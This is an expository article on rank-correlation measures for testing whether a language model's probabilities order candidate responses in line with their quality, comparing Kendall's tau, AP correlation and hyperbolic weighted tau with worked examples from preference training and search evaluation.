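# Top-weighted rank agreement for judging whether a policy orders its best responses correctly

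## What it means for a policy to rank its responses

Top-weighted rank agreement is a family of measures that compare two orderings of the same items and give more weight to a disagreement near the top of the list than to the same disagreement near the bottom. Much of the theory comes from the study of search engines, whose users seldom read past the first few results. The same comparison applies to a language model's responses to a prompt, which can be ordered by how probable the model makes them or by how good people judge them to be. If training has aligned the model with what people want, the two orders would ideally match.

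A *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *candidate set* is the fixed list of responses to one prompt that a researcher wants to rank. The *policy ranking* sorts the candidates by the policy's probabilities, and the *quality ranking* sorts them by how good they are. The *tail* is the low end of the quality ranking.

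### How a policy scores a whole response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. For a prompt x and a response y of L tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

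A researcher can feed the model any response, including one it did not write, and read off the probability of each token in turn.

Generating text requires a rule for choosing each token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to its probability. A temperature setting T reshapes the distribution before the draw. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, values near 0 concentrate it on the most probable token (which amounts to greedy decoding), and very high values flatten it until all tokens are about equally likely. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, commonly 0.9 to 0.95. Best-of-n draws n whole responses, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. The simplest scorer, according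 to *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025), is a reward model, a separately trained network that outputs a number for how good a response is.

Greedy decoding does not always produce the policy's top-ranked response. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that each greedy choice is only locally the best. Suppose a response starts with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and with "No" with probability 0.4, and that the most likely continuation has probability 0.3 after "Yes" and 0.9 after "No". Greedy decoding starts with "Yes", so its response has a probability of at most 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, while the most likely response starting with "No" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

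### Length

Multiplying token probabilities penalises long responses, because a log-probability is never above zero and each further token therefore lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. *LBR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this bias in models that recommend products by generating their titles. The usual remedy is the *length-normalised log-likelihood*, the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities divided by the number of tokens. This can reverse the order. For example, if a short answer has 5 tokens, each with probability 0.5, and a long answer has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.8, the short answer has the higher total probability (about 0.031 against 0.012), but the long answer has the higher length-normalised log-likelihood (about −0.22 against −0.69).

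Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, object that it is unclear how to sample from the normalised score, so an order based on it may mean little in practice. In the example, a policy sampling at temperature 1 writes the short answer nearly three times as often as the long one, regardless of the averages. They still report both versions, and the choice matters a good deal. One chat model agreed with human raters on 42% of pairs by raw probability and on 54% after normalisation.

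There is still a decent case for normalising by length. Preferred responses tend to be longer, so raw totals penalise a policy for reasons that have little to do with how well it ranks responses by quality. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) normalise for this reason in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. A score can also remain useful after it loses its direct probabilistic meaning. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) acknowledges that the normalised figure is no longer the probability of generating a response, yet its uncertainty measure worked best on long answers with normalisation.

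But normalising by length can overcorrect and favour long responses. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that tokens late in a response have higher log-probabilities than early ones because the model has more context, which raises the average for long responses. Li and colleagues found that plain normalisation made their recommender favour long titles. Part of that effect is specific to their setting, where the program only allows titles from a catalogue, so the last words of a long title are often the only ones possible.

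Raw probability is the chance that the policy, sampling at temperature 1, writes exactly this text, so claims about what a model will write should use it. The normalised score makes it easier to compare candidates of very different lengths, but it no longer measures how often the policy would produce them.

### Probability and wording

Even between responses of equal length, probability reflects more than quality. Researchers have long used a text's probability as a stand-in for its quality, assuming that more probable text is more human-like and therefore better. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) re-examines this assumption. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a simple counterexample in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*. Asked what to call a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, a model can correctly answer "heart attack"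 or "myocardial infarction", but it will give "heart attack" far more probability because people use that term more. The probabilities of all possible answers must also sum to 1, so these two cannot both be highly probable, however good they are.

The same thing happens in longer texts. One of their prompts asks for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. The model gave a short, generic email with too few placeholders a higher probability than one that followed the instruction. They correct for this by subtracting the log-probability that the model gives the same text when a prompt requests an *incorrect* answer, which removes some of the advantage of common wording. Most studies of rank agreement use uncorrected probabilities, so some of the disagreements they count are about phrasing.

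### Where the quality ranking comes from

Preference datasets differ in who or what decides which response is better. Chen and colleagues used six that together cover most of the options. Crowdworkers compared pairs of responses for Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. GPT-4 annotated the UltraFeedback dataset as a judge model (a language model instructed to grade or compare texts). Two other datasets rely on votes. In the one from Reddit, a reply counts as better than another if it was posted later but still got more upvotes. Most preference datasets have a single rater per comparison or publish only the majority verdict, so a reader cannot tell a unanimous preference from a narrow one.

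Reward models are cheaper and score every candidate, which makes a full ranking easy, but they have biases of their own. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model it tested, though in different directions. An older model gave wordy answers higher scores, while efforts to remove that bias from newer models could leave them scoring concise wrong answers above correct ones. Since length also affects the policy's scores, a policy ranking and a quality ranking can agree partly because length shifts both in the same direction.

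Where automatic checkers can be used, such as tests that run a piece of code, the judgment does not depend on personal taste. But these checkers usually return only pass or fail, so five responses fall into at most two levels and many pairs tie.

The candidate responses can come from the policy or from elsewhere. For each prompt, Haldar and colleagues collected five responses from other instruction-following models of different strengths, ordered them with a reward model, and kept only prompts on which neighbouring scores were at least 0.5 apart. They then computed each response's probability under the policy they were testing. Before the prompts were filtered, the weakest model's response came last on about 80% of them, so the lowest-ranked candidates come largely from one small model.

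Scoring fixed candidates in this way is an *off-policy* test. An *on-policy* test judges text that the model generates, most often by *win rate*, which is how often a judge prefers one model's text to another's. A similar choice arises in *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether a model, asked yes or no, endorses the answers it finds probable. Earlier work looked only at a model's own top answers, but *RankAlign* scores a wider set that includes answers the model would rarely give, because people also use models to judge text from other sources.

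The off-policy test is repeatable and uses few resources. *AMaPO* (2025) tracks training with such a test because win rates require too many. But a model could learn to tell good responses from bad ones in a fixed list and still write poorly. Chen and colleagues make this point about their own measure and explicitly do not recommend it as a gauge of model quality.

### Measures of agreement

Most of the measures compare candidates in pairs. Two candidates form a *concordant* pair if the policy ranking and the quality ranking put them in the same order, and a *discordant* pair if the two rankings put them in opposite orders. A list of n candidates has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a list of five has ten pairs.

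*Ranking accuracy* is the share of preference pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the other one. Chen and colleagues define it for datasets with two responses per prompt. (For longer lists they switch to a much harsher rule, under which the policy scores only if it gets the entire order right.)

Ranking accuracy is easily confused with *reward accuracy*, which belongs to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of training on human preferences. Reward accuracy compares how much each response's probability has changed relative to a *reference model*, usually the model before that training. Suppose the preferred response's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 while the rejected one's falls from 0.008 to 0.006. The pair is correct under reward accuracy because the preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less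 likely, but it is wrong under ranking accuracy because the policy is still three times as likely to write the rejected response.

*Kendall's tau* is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. If no candidates tie, it equals twice the share of concordant pairs minus 1, so the two measures carry the same information.

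*Spearman's correlation* is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two lists of ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of candidates and d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. Squaring d means that one large displacement lowers the correlation more than several small ones that add up to the same distance. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of prompts on which the policy's most probable candidate is also the best one, so the order of the other candidates doesn't affect it.

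### One swapped pair

Suppose a candidate set has five responses to a factual question. A is correct and clear, B is correct with a small omission, C is vague, D is wrong, and E is gibberish, so the quality ranking is A, B, C, D, E. Below are each measure's scores for four possible policy rankings, with ranking accuracy computed over all ten pairs.

| Policy ranking | Discordant pairs | Ranking accuracy | Kendall's tau | Spearman's correlation | Best response first? |
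| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A B C D E | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | yes |
| B A C D E | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | no |
| A B C E D | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | yes |
| E A B C D | 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | no |

In the second row the policy has swapped the two best responses, and in the third the two worst. Each swap leaves nine concordant pairs and one discordant pair, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 both times. Spearman's correlation is also the same for both swaps. Only top-1 accuracy differs between the two policies, but it excludes the order of all responses below first place.

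The last two rows are easy to confuse because both could be described as mistakes about the bad responses. In A B C E D, two poor responses have swapped places, but the policy is still less likely to write either of them than any better response. In E A B C D, a poor response has moved above good ones, and gibberish is now the most probable candidate. An argument that the order of the tail hardly matters may well hold for A B C E D, but it doesn't apply to E A B C D, even though E belongs to the tail in both.

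Kendall's tau does distinguish these two cases, since moving E to the top puts it above four better responses and adds four discordant pairs. Top-1 accuracy can miss a milder error, such as the order A B E C D, where gibberish ranks above a vague answer and a wrong one but the best response is still first. Because tau counts all discordant pairs equally, it gives the same score whether a policy swaps A and B or D and E. The position-weighted distances in *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026), for instance, make a swap of neighbours count for less the lower it occurs. Should a test of alignment give the same score to a policy that misjudges the two responses most worth writing as to one that misjudges two that nobody wants?

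## The case for counting every pair equally

One argument for counting every pair equally is that the resulting measure, Kendall's tau, is easy to interpret. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, explain it as the probability that both rankings put two randomly chosen items in the same order, minus the probability that they don't. A tau of 0.8 means that the two rankings agree on a random pair 90% of the time, and a tau of 0 means that they agree half the time, as two unrelated rankings would. Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *When Rank Order Isn't Enough*, interpret (1 − tau)/2 as the share of pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders. The number of these discordant pairs is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. For example, E A B C D is four swaps away from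 the quality ranking.

Tau's probabilistic interpretation is convenient, but other measures can have a similar one. Yilmaz and colleagues give tau's interpretation in a paper arguing that tau is poorly suited to search engines, and they designed their replacement, AP correlation, to have a probabilistic meaning too.

Tau also works when nobody knows where in a list a pair belongs. Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, and a rater who prefers one may think both are excellent or both are terrible. A top-weighted measure isn't useful for such a pair, but ranking accuracy, which carries the same information as tau, still works. With longer lists, tau uses every comparison. Ordering five responses produces ten comparisons, and top-1 accuracy uses only the four that involve the best response.

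Tau also has the same value whichever ranking is the reference, unlike AP correlation (Ferro, 2017, *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?*). This symmetry is most useful when neither ranking is clearly the truth, for example when the quality scores come from a biased reward model.

Hardy and Kim (2026) explicitly defend tau as a measure of alignment in *Knowledge without Wisdom*. They had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on several aspects of teaching. They compared these ratings with trained experts' ratings and with estimates of how much more each teacher's students had learned than their earlier results predicted. They used tau to measure how closely two sets of ratings agreed on the order of the lessons.

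They chose this method because it works with any type of data and counts only the direction of each comparison, which reduces the effect of noise and lets a harsh rater and a lenient one agree perfectly. They used it to compare the models with a baseline that simply ranked more experienced teachers higher, and to show that models closer to the experts' ratings were often no closer to what students learned.

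Log-probabilities and reward scores are also on unrelated scales, so the point about scale applies to policies too. But every rank measure ignores scale, including the top-weighted ones, so most of what Hardy and Kim say supports using ranks but doesn't settle how to weight them. Their setting also differs from a policy's. They rank lessons that students actually sat through, including the bad ones, whereas a bad response in a candidate set may be one that the policy would almost never write.

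### Why training should order the whole list

A stronger argument for including the tail comes from the theory of preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model gives each response y a score r(y). Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average value of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

over the responses that π generates. Here π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. A small β allows large changes.

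Chen and colleagues work out how a perfectly trained policy, π*, would order any two responses. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the average. This requires the expression above to have the same value for every response, which gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dividing this equation for one response by the same equation for another cancels Z:

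π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

The last step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about preferences. It says that the share of raters who prefer y₁ is a = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))), so a/(1 − a) = exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). Substituting this gives

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × (a/(1 − a))^(1/β)

DPO doesn't use a separate reward model but has the same optimum, because its loss is lowest when the preferences implied by the policy's probabilities match the true share of raters who prefer each response.

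Perfect training multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends only on β and on the share a of raters who prefer the response. If 80% prefer it, a/(1 − a) is 4, so the factor is 4 at β = 1 and 4¹⁰, or about one million, at β = 0.1.

| Raters who prefer the response | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 0.5 | Factor at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 55% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
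| 80% | 4 | 16 | about 1 million |
| 95% | 19 | 361 | about 6 trillion |

The formula doesn't depend on where the two responses rank in the list. If 80% of raters prefer a wrong answer to gibberish, perfect training changes the odds between them by as much as it would for the two best responses if 80% preferred one to the other. Pairs near the bottom of the list therefore also test what the policy has learned.

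Pairs near the bottom of the ranking may even be a better test than pairs near the top. Suppose 95% of raters prefer the wrong answer D to the gibberish E, but only 55% prefer the complete answer A to B, which has a small omission. At β = 0.1, training should multiply D's odds against E by about six trillion and A's odds against B by about seven. If the reference model had no preference within either pair, a policy that ranks E above D is much further from its training target than one that ranks B above A.

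The reference model can outweigh even a factor of one million, though, because the probabilities of whole responses can differ by more than that. Suppose two responses are 100 tokens each, and the reference model gives the tokens of the worse response a (geometric) average probability of 0.50 and those of the better one 0.42. The worse response is then (0.50/0.42)¹⁰⁰, or about 37 million, times as likely as the better one under the reference model. If 80% of raters prefer the better response and β is 0.1, even a perfectly trained policy will still make the worse one about 36 times as likely. To reverse the order, just over 85% of raters would have to prefer the better response.

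Real training also stops short of the optimum. Chen and colleagues prove that a policy orders a pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and c is the log of the reference model's odds against the preferred response. The loss on every pair is 0.69 before training. To order the pair correctly, it would have to fall to 0.16 in the example above, and below 0.007 with c = 50. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, DPO rarely corrected a wrong order.

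So a discordant pair may reflect a strong preference the reference model already had, perhaps for shorter text or more common wording, even if training moved the odds in the right direction. This is a reason for caution about treating every discordant pair as a failure to learn, but it doesn't justify giving more weight to pairs near the top, because nothing in the formula implies that the reference model disagrees with raters less often there.

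The formula also needs the true share of raters. With a single rater per pair, the recorded share is always 100% and the factor is infinite, so Chen and colleagues warn against treating one person's vote as unanimity.

The standard training losses also ignore position. Researchers train a reward model by minimising −log σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), averaged over pairs in which raters preferred y₁. DPO uses the same loss with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in place of r(y). A pair affects training more when the model has the preference wrong, because the loss is steeper there, but this depends on the difference between the two scores, not on where the responses rank in a longer list. Of the ten pairs in a list of five, only four include the best response, so a policy trained on all ten learns mostly from pairs without it.

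Tau tests the policy on the same pairs as the training loss, with the same weights, so it is a faithful test of whether training achieved its stated objective. It doesn't show that the objective was right. If the loss puts too little weight on the best responses, so does tau.

### The 0.9 threshold

Information retrieval researchers often treat two rankings with a tau of 0.9 or more as "effectively equivalent". The habit goes back to the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Research groups run their search systems on the same queries, and assessors judge which of the documents found are relevant. Assessors often disagree, so the results could have depended on who did the judging. Voorhees (2000) tested this in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* by ranking the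 systems with different sets of judgments, and found that the rankings correlated very highly. A NIST slide from a similar exercise, *Compute Correlation among Rankings*, gives a mean tau of about 0.96 between rankings that used different single assessors' judgments.

Because changing the assessor leaves tau this high, researchers may be inclined to dismiss similarly small differences between rankings as noise. According to Ferro, Voorhees took a tau of at least 0.9 to mean that rankings were equivalent and a tau below 0.8 to mean that they had changed noticeably, and other researchers then adopted these figures as thresholds. In 2008, Yilmaz and colleagues wrote that most authors who used tau aimed for 0.9 and called their method good if it scored higher.

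Sanderson and Soboroff's *Problems with Kendall's Tau* (2007) found that decisions based on such thresholds are less reliable than researchers had assumed. Ferro quotes their observation that tau tends to be higher when the systems' scores cover a wide range, since systems with very different scores are easier to order.

Suppose a policy ranks five good answers and orders six of the ten pairs correctly, for a tau of 0.2. A researcher adds five pieces of gibberish, and the policy ranks all five below the good answers, in random order. This adds 25 concordant pairs of a good answer with gibberish and, on average, five concordant and five discordant pairs within the gibberish. Tau rises to an average of (36 − 9)/45 = 0.6, although the policy is no better at ordering good answers.

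*On rank correlation and the distance between rankings* (2009) raises a related problem. Search systems are often correlated with one another, which practically guarantees a positive and significant tau between two ways of evaluating them. Candidate responses could raise tau in a similar way. In the dataset that Haldar and colleagues built, the weakest model's response usually came last. On prompts where it did, a policy that put that response last and ordered the other four at random would get seven of ten pairs right on average, for a tau of 0.4.

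The 0.9 threshold also works poorly for short lists. One TREC collection that Kutlu and colleagues analysed has 129 systems and 8,256 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 allows about 413 discordant pairs. With five responses and no ties, tau moves in steps of 0.2. A single list can score 0.8 or 1 but not 0.9, so the threshold only makes sense for an average over many prompts.

These objections concern a fixed cut-off and apply less to comparisons between policies on the same candidates. Ferro tested the effect of removing low-performing systems, using eight evaluation measures on seven TREC collections. Tau values changed, but the comparisons between measures led to much the same conclusions. A researcher can reasonably report that one policy has a higher tau than another on the same candidate set without giving 0.9 any special meaning.

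### Are weights arbitrary?

Critics of weighted measures often object that somebody has to choose the weights. Yilmaz and colleagues also want to emphasise the top, but they criticise earlier weighted versions of tau because researchers must fix arbitrary weights in advance and good weights are hard to define.

The choice of weights can decide which policy wins. Suppose the correct order of five responses is A B C D E. Policy P ranks them B A C D E, with the two best swapped, and policy Q ranks them A B E D C, with the last three reversed. If the pair A and B has a weight of w and every other pair has a weight of 1, the weighted tau is (9 − w)/(9 + w) for P and (3 + w)/(9 + w) for Q. With equal weights, P wins by 0.8 to 0.4. The scores are equal at w = 3, and Q wins at any higher w. Anyone who prefers Q can therefore make it win by weighting the top pair four times as heavily as each of the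 others.

Weights could also depend on something other than position. Kutlu and colleagues object that tau ignores how much two items differ. In 11 TREC collections, between 22% and 37% of system pairs did not differ significantly, but tau penalises a swap between two such systems as heavily as one between systems that clearly differ. Their alternative accounts for significance, using two penalties that the user has to set.

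The odds formula supports a similar objection for responses. When raters are evenly split on a pair, the factor is 1 and perfect training keeps the reference model's order, so we can't infer anything about what the policy learned from how it orders that pair. This is a reason to give doubtful pairs less weight, both at the top of the list and in the tail.

Equal weights are also open to the charge of arbitrariness, because setting w to 1 is a choice that needs a defence as much as any other. Kumar and Vassilvitskii's *Generalized Distances between Rankings* extends tau with weights for positions and for individual items. Ordinary tau is the case in which all the weights are equal.

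Weighting every pair equally doesn't guarantee equal emphasis on good and bad responses either. In the example with five good answers and five pieces of gibberish, only 10 of the 45 pairs, or 22%, compare two good answers. With ten pieces of gibberish, the share would fall below 10%. Whoever assembles the candidate set therefore affects how much the order of the good answers counts, probably without meaning to.

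## The case for giving the top more weight

Tau can be high despite serious mistakes among the best items, because pairs of those items make up only a small share of all pairs. Yilmaz and colleagues found a clear example in the TREC 8 evaluation. The full method of ranking the systems requires many human relevance judgments, so researchers look for methods that need fewer. One is depth-1 pooling, in which assessors judge only the documents that some system returned as its first result.

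The simplified method's ranking of all the systems agreed with the full method's at a tau of 0.733, but tau was −0.378 among the ten best systems and 0.955 among the ten worst. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so the simplified method misordered 31 pairs among the ten best and only one among the ten worst. Someone choosing between the ten best systems would have done better to reverse its ranking. When assessors judged the first six results of each system, the overall tau rose to 0.898, just below the customary threshold of 0.9, but tau among the ten best was still only 0.156.

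With 129 systems, as in the TREC collection described earlier, 45 of the 8,256 pairs, or about 0.5%, are between two of the ten best systems. Reversing the order of those ten would lower a perfect tau by only about 0.01.

Yilmaz and colleagues argue that errors at the top should count more because the aim at TREC is to identify the best systems. With a different aim, the same reasoning can support giving more weight to the other end of a list. They mention predicting which queries a search engine will handle badly, where the most difficult queries matter most.

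### AP correlation

Yilmaz and colleagues built their replacement for tau from *average precision*, a common score for a list of search results. Precision at rank r is the share of the first r results that are relevant, and average precision is the mean of this share over the ranks that hold relevant results. If the only two relevant results are at ranks 1 and 4, average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Moving the first one down to rank 3 lowers it to (1/3 + 2/4)/2 ≈ 0.42.

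Average precision is also the expected result of a random experiment. Pick a relevant document at random, pick a second document at or above its rank, and record whether the second one is relevant. AP correlation adapts this experiment to two rankings. For a policy ranking and a quality ranking of the same n candidates, the steps are:

1. Pick any candidate in the policy ranking except the first, at random.
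2. Pick one of the candidates above it, at random.
3. Record 1 if the quality ranking has the two in the same order, and 0 if it doesn't.

Let C(i) be the number of candidates that the policy correctly places above the one at rank i. There are i − 1 candidates above rank i, so once step 1 has picked that rank, the chance of recording a 1 is C(i)/(i − 1). Step 1 picks each of the n − 1 ranks equally often, so the expected result is

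q = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1), summing over i = 2, …, n

and AP correlation is 2q − 1, which runs from −1 to 1 like tau. Tau comes from the same experiment if step 2 picks from all the other candidates instead of only those above.

Yilmaz and colleagues illustrate the difference with two rankings of eight systems whose true order is 1 to 8. The first ranking, 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8, has its mistakes in the top half, and the second, 1 2 3 4 8 7 5 6, has them in the bottom half. Each has 5 discordant pairs out of 28, so tau is (23 − 5)/28 = 0.643 for both. The values of C(i)/(i − 1) are very different:

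| Ranking | i = 2 | i = 3 | i = 4 | i = 5 | i = 6 | i = 7 | i = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8 | 0/1 | 0/2 | 1/3 | 4/4 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 7/7 |
| 1 2 3 4 8 7 5 6 | 1/1 | 2/2 | 3/3 | 4/4 | 4/5 | 4/6 | 5/7 |

The averages are 0.619 for the first ranking and 0.883 for the second, so their AP correlations are about 0.24 and 0.77. Rank 2 has only one item above it, so getting that pair wrong loses the rank's whole contribution. At rank 8, one wrong pair loses a seventh of the contribution. The pair in the top two places therefore counts seven times as much as the pair in the bottom two.

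These weights follow from the experiment, so no one has to set them by hand. Yilmaz and colleagues objected to earlier weighted versions of tau because those required hand-set weights. But choosing this experiment over tau's is still a choice about how much the top matters.

### What a gap between AP correlation and tau means

Yilmaz and colleagues prove that AP correlation and tau are equal in expectation when errors are spread evenly over the list. Suppose each pair has the same probability q of being in the right order, regardless of its position. Then C(i) is q(i − 1) on average, so each rank contributes q and the expected AP correlation is 2q − 1. The expected tau is also 2q − 1, because on average a share q of all pairs is concordant.

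AP correlation is lower than tau on average when errors become more frequent towards the top of the ranking, and higher when they become more frequent towards the bottom. This is because tau weights each rank by the number of items above it, so rank 8 counts seven times as much as rank 2, whereas AP correlation gives both ranks the same weight. Comparing the two measures helps to locate the errors, though not with certainty, since some uneven patterns of error can also put AP correlation above tau.

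The TREC 8 data match the theorem's prediction. Depth-1 pooling made many errors among the best systems, and its AP correlation was 0.609 against a tau of 0.733. Reversing both rankings, so that the best systems became the worst, left tau at 0.733 but raised AP correlation to 0.760. A third ranking with the same tau but randomly placed errors had an AP correlation of 0.736.

The difference can also change a practical conclusion. Sanderson and Joho had proposed another way to make fewer judgments, which was to judge only the documents found by a single *manual run*, a search in which a person takes part. They supported it with taus of 0.9 or more. Yilmaz and colleagues re-examined one such run from TREC 7. Over all systems, tau was 0.954 but AP correlation was only 0.864, and the system ranked first using these judgments was actually the eleventh best. With a manual run from TREC 8, the order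 of the leading systems got worse when they added the manual systems to the automatic ones. AP correlation fell from 0.876 to 0.854, but tau rose slightly, from 0.940 to 0.945.

They also generated random rankings of 50 items. Those with a tau of 0.9 had errors throughout the list, while those with an AP correlation of 0.9 rarely had any near the top. A researcher who used 0.9 on AP correlation as the threshold would therefore be more confident about the best items but less confident about the rest.

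All of this is good evidence that AP correlation detects errors at the top. But it can't establish that these errors deserve more weight, because that depends on what the ranking is used for.

AP correlation is also awkward for testing policies because the weight of a pair depends only on the rank of its lower member. Suppose the quality ranking is A B C D E and a policy ranks the responses B C D E A, with the best response last. The policy loses only the last rank's contribution, so AP correlation is 2 × (3/4) − 1 = 0.5. The ranking B A C D E, which only swaps the two best responses, also scores 0.5. If the other responses are in the right order, putting the best one anywhere below first place gives the same AP correlation.

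### Hyperbolic weighted tau

The weighted tau that Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, proposes uses both members of a pair. An item at rank r has weight 1/r, and the weight of a pair is the sum of the weights of its two items. (Vigna counts ranks from 0 and so writes 1/(r + 1).) The weighted tau is

(weight of concordant pairs − weight of discordant pairs) / (weight of all pairs)

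if there are no ties. Vigna's main reason for designing it was that AP correlation can't handle ties, which are very common in his data. The ranks can come from either ranking, and when neither is the obvious reference he calculates the measure once with each and takes the average. The figures below are such averages.

For eight items, the weights of all pairs add up to 7 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or about 19.03. In the ranking 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8, the five discordant pairs weigh 4.75 using the true ranks and 5.67 using the ranks in the list itself. The resulting coefficients are 0.50 and 0.40, which average about 0.45. In 1 2 3 4 8 7 5 6, the discordant pairs weigh 1.54 and 1.64, and the average coefficient is about 0.83. The gap between the two rankings is smaller than under AP correlation (0.24 and 0.77).

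Here are the three measures for the earlier example of five responses, where A is the best and E is gibberish:

| Policy ranking | Kendall's tau | AP correlation | Hyperbolic weighted tau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A B C D E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B A C D E | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A B C E D | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| E A B C D | 0.2 | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| B C D E A | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

Both top-weighted measures penalise swapping the two best responses more than swapping the two worst, four times as much for AP correlation and a little over three times as much for hyperbolic weighted tau. Both also heavily penalise ranking gibberish first, but only the weighted tau heavily penalises ranking the best response far down.

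Adding the two items' weights matters. An earlier weighted tau, by Grace Shieh, multiplies them, and Vigna objects that swapping the first and last items then barely affects the score. With 1,000 candidates, the product is 1 × 1/1,000 = 0.001 for the best and worst responses and 1/10 × 1/11 ≈ 0.009 for the responses at ranks 10 and 11. A policy that preferred the worst response to the best would therefore be penalized about a ninth as much as one that swapped the responses at ranks 10 and 11. Adding the weights gives 1.001 for the first pair and 0.19 for the second.

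Adding the weights also makes it easy to limit a comparison to the top k items. If every item below rank k has a weight of zero, pairs entirely below the cut have no effect, while a pair with one item above it keeps that item's weight. Multiplying the weights would give such a pair a weight of zero too, so ranking a poor response from below the cut over a good one from above it would not lower the score.

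### How fast the weights should fall

Vigna tested different rates of decay on the English Wikipedia, ranking its roughly four million articles at the time by several scores of importance. *Indegree* is the number of links to an article, and *PageRank* also takes account of how important the linking articles are. *Harmonic centrality* and *closeness* depend on how few links separate an article from others, but closeness gives absurdly high scores to articles that are almost isolated. The top 20 articles by indegree and by PageRank are mostly the same, with the United States first in both, while the top article by closeness is Kharqan Rural District.

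Tau doesn't reflect this. Tau between indegree and PageRank is only 0.75, and researchers take values below 0.8 as a sign of noticeable change. Tau between harmonic centrality and closeness is 0.92, the highest of all, because the two agree almost exactly on 89% of articles. Much of the disagreement between the sensible scores is in the tail. Among articles with only one or two incoming links, tau between indegree and PageRank falls to 0.31.

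Vigna then applied weights that fall logarithmically, hyperbolically (1/r) and quadratically (1/r²):

| Scores compared | Kendall's tau | Logarithmic weights | Hyperbolic weights | Quadratic weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indegree and PageRank | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Indegree and harmonic centrality | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Indegree and closeness | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

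Logarithmic weights barely change tau. Quadratic weights separate closeness from the other scores but make those others look identical, although harmonic centrality has a somewhat different top 20. Hyperbolic weights show both the large difference for closeness and the small one for harmonic centrality.

Under quadratic weights, the first item holds about 61% of the total weight even in a list of millions, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly but without limit. With four million articles it is about 15.8, so the first article holds only about 6% of the total weight and the lower ranks keep some influence.

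Vigna's test is partly circular, because he judges the measures mainly by whether they match his reading of the top 20 lists, which necessarily favours measures that emphasise the top. He acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal. A better argument for hyperbolic weights is that they led him to an unexpected finding. They gave a correlation of 0.65 between PageRank and closeness, far higher than those between closeness and the other scores. He traced this to PageRank ranking small, isolated groups of pages too high, which ordinary tau had not revealed.

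The best rate for four million articles may not be the best for five responses. In a list of five, hyperbolic weights already give the first response 44% of the total. The choice of rate also affects the earlier comparison between policy P, which ranks the responses B A C D E, and policy Q, which ranks them A B E D C. Taking 1/log₂(r + 1), a common discount in search evaluation, as the logarithmic weight, the scores are:

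| Measure | Policy P | Policy Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kendall's tau | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Logarithmic weighted tau | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Hyperbolic weighted tau | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| AP correlation | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Quadratic weighted tau | 0.57 | 0.85 |

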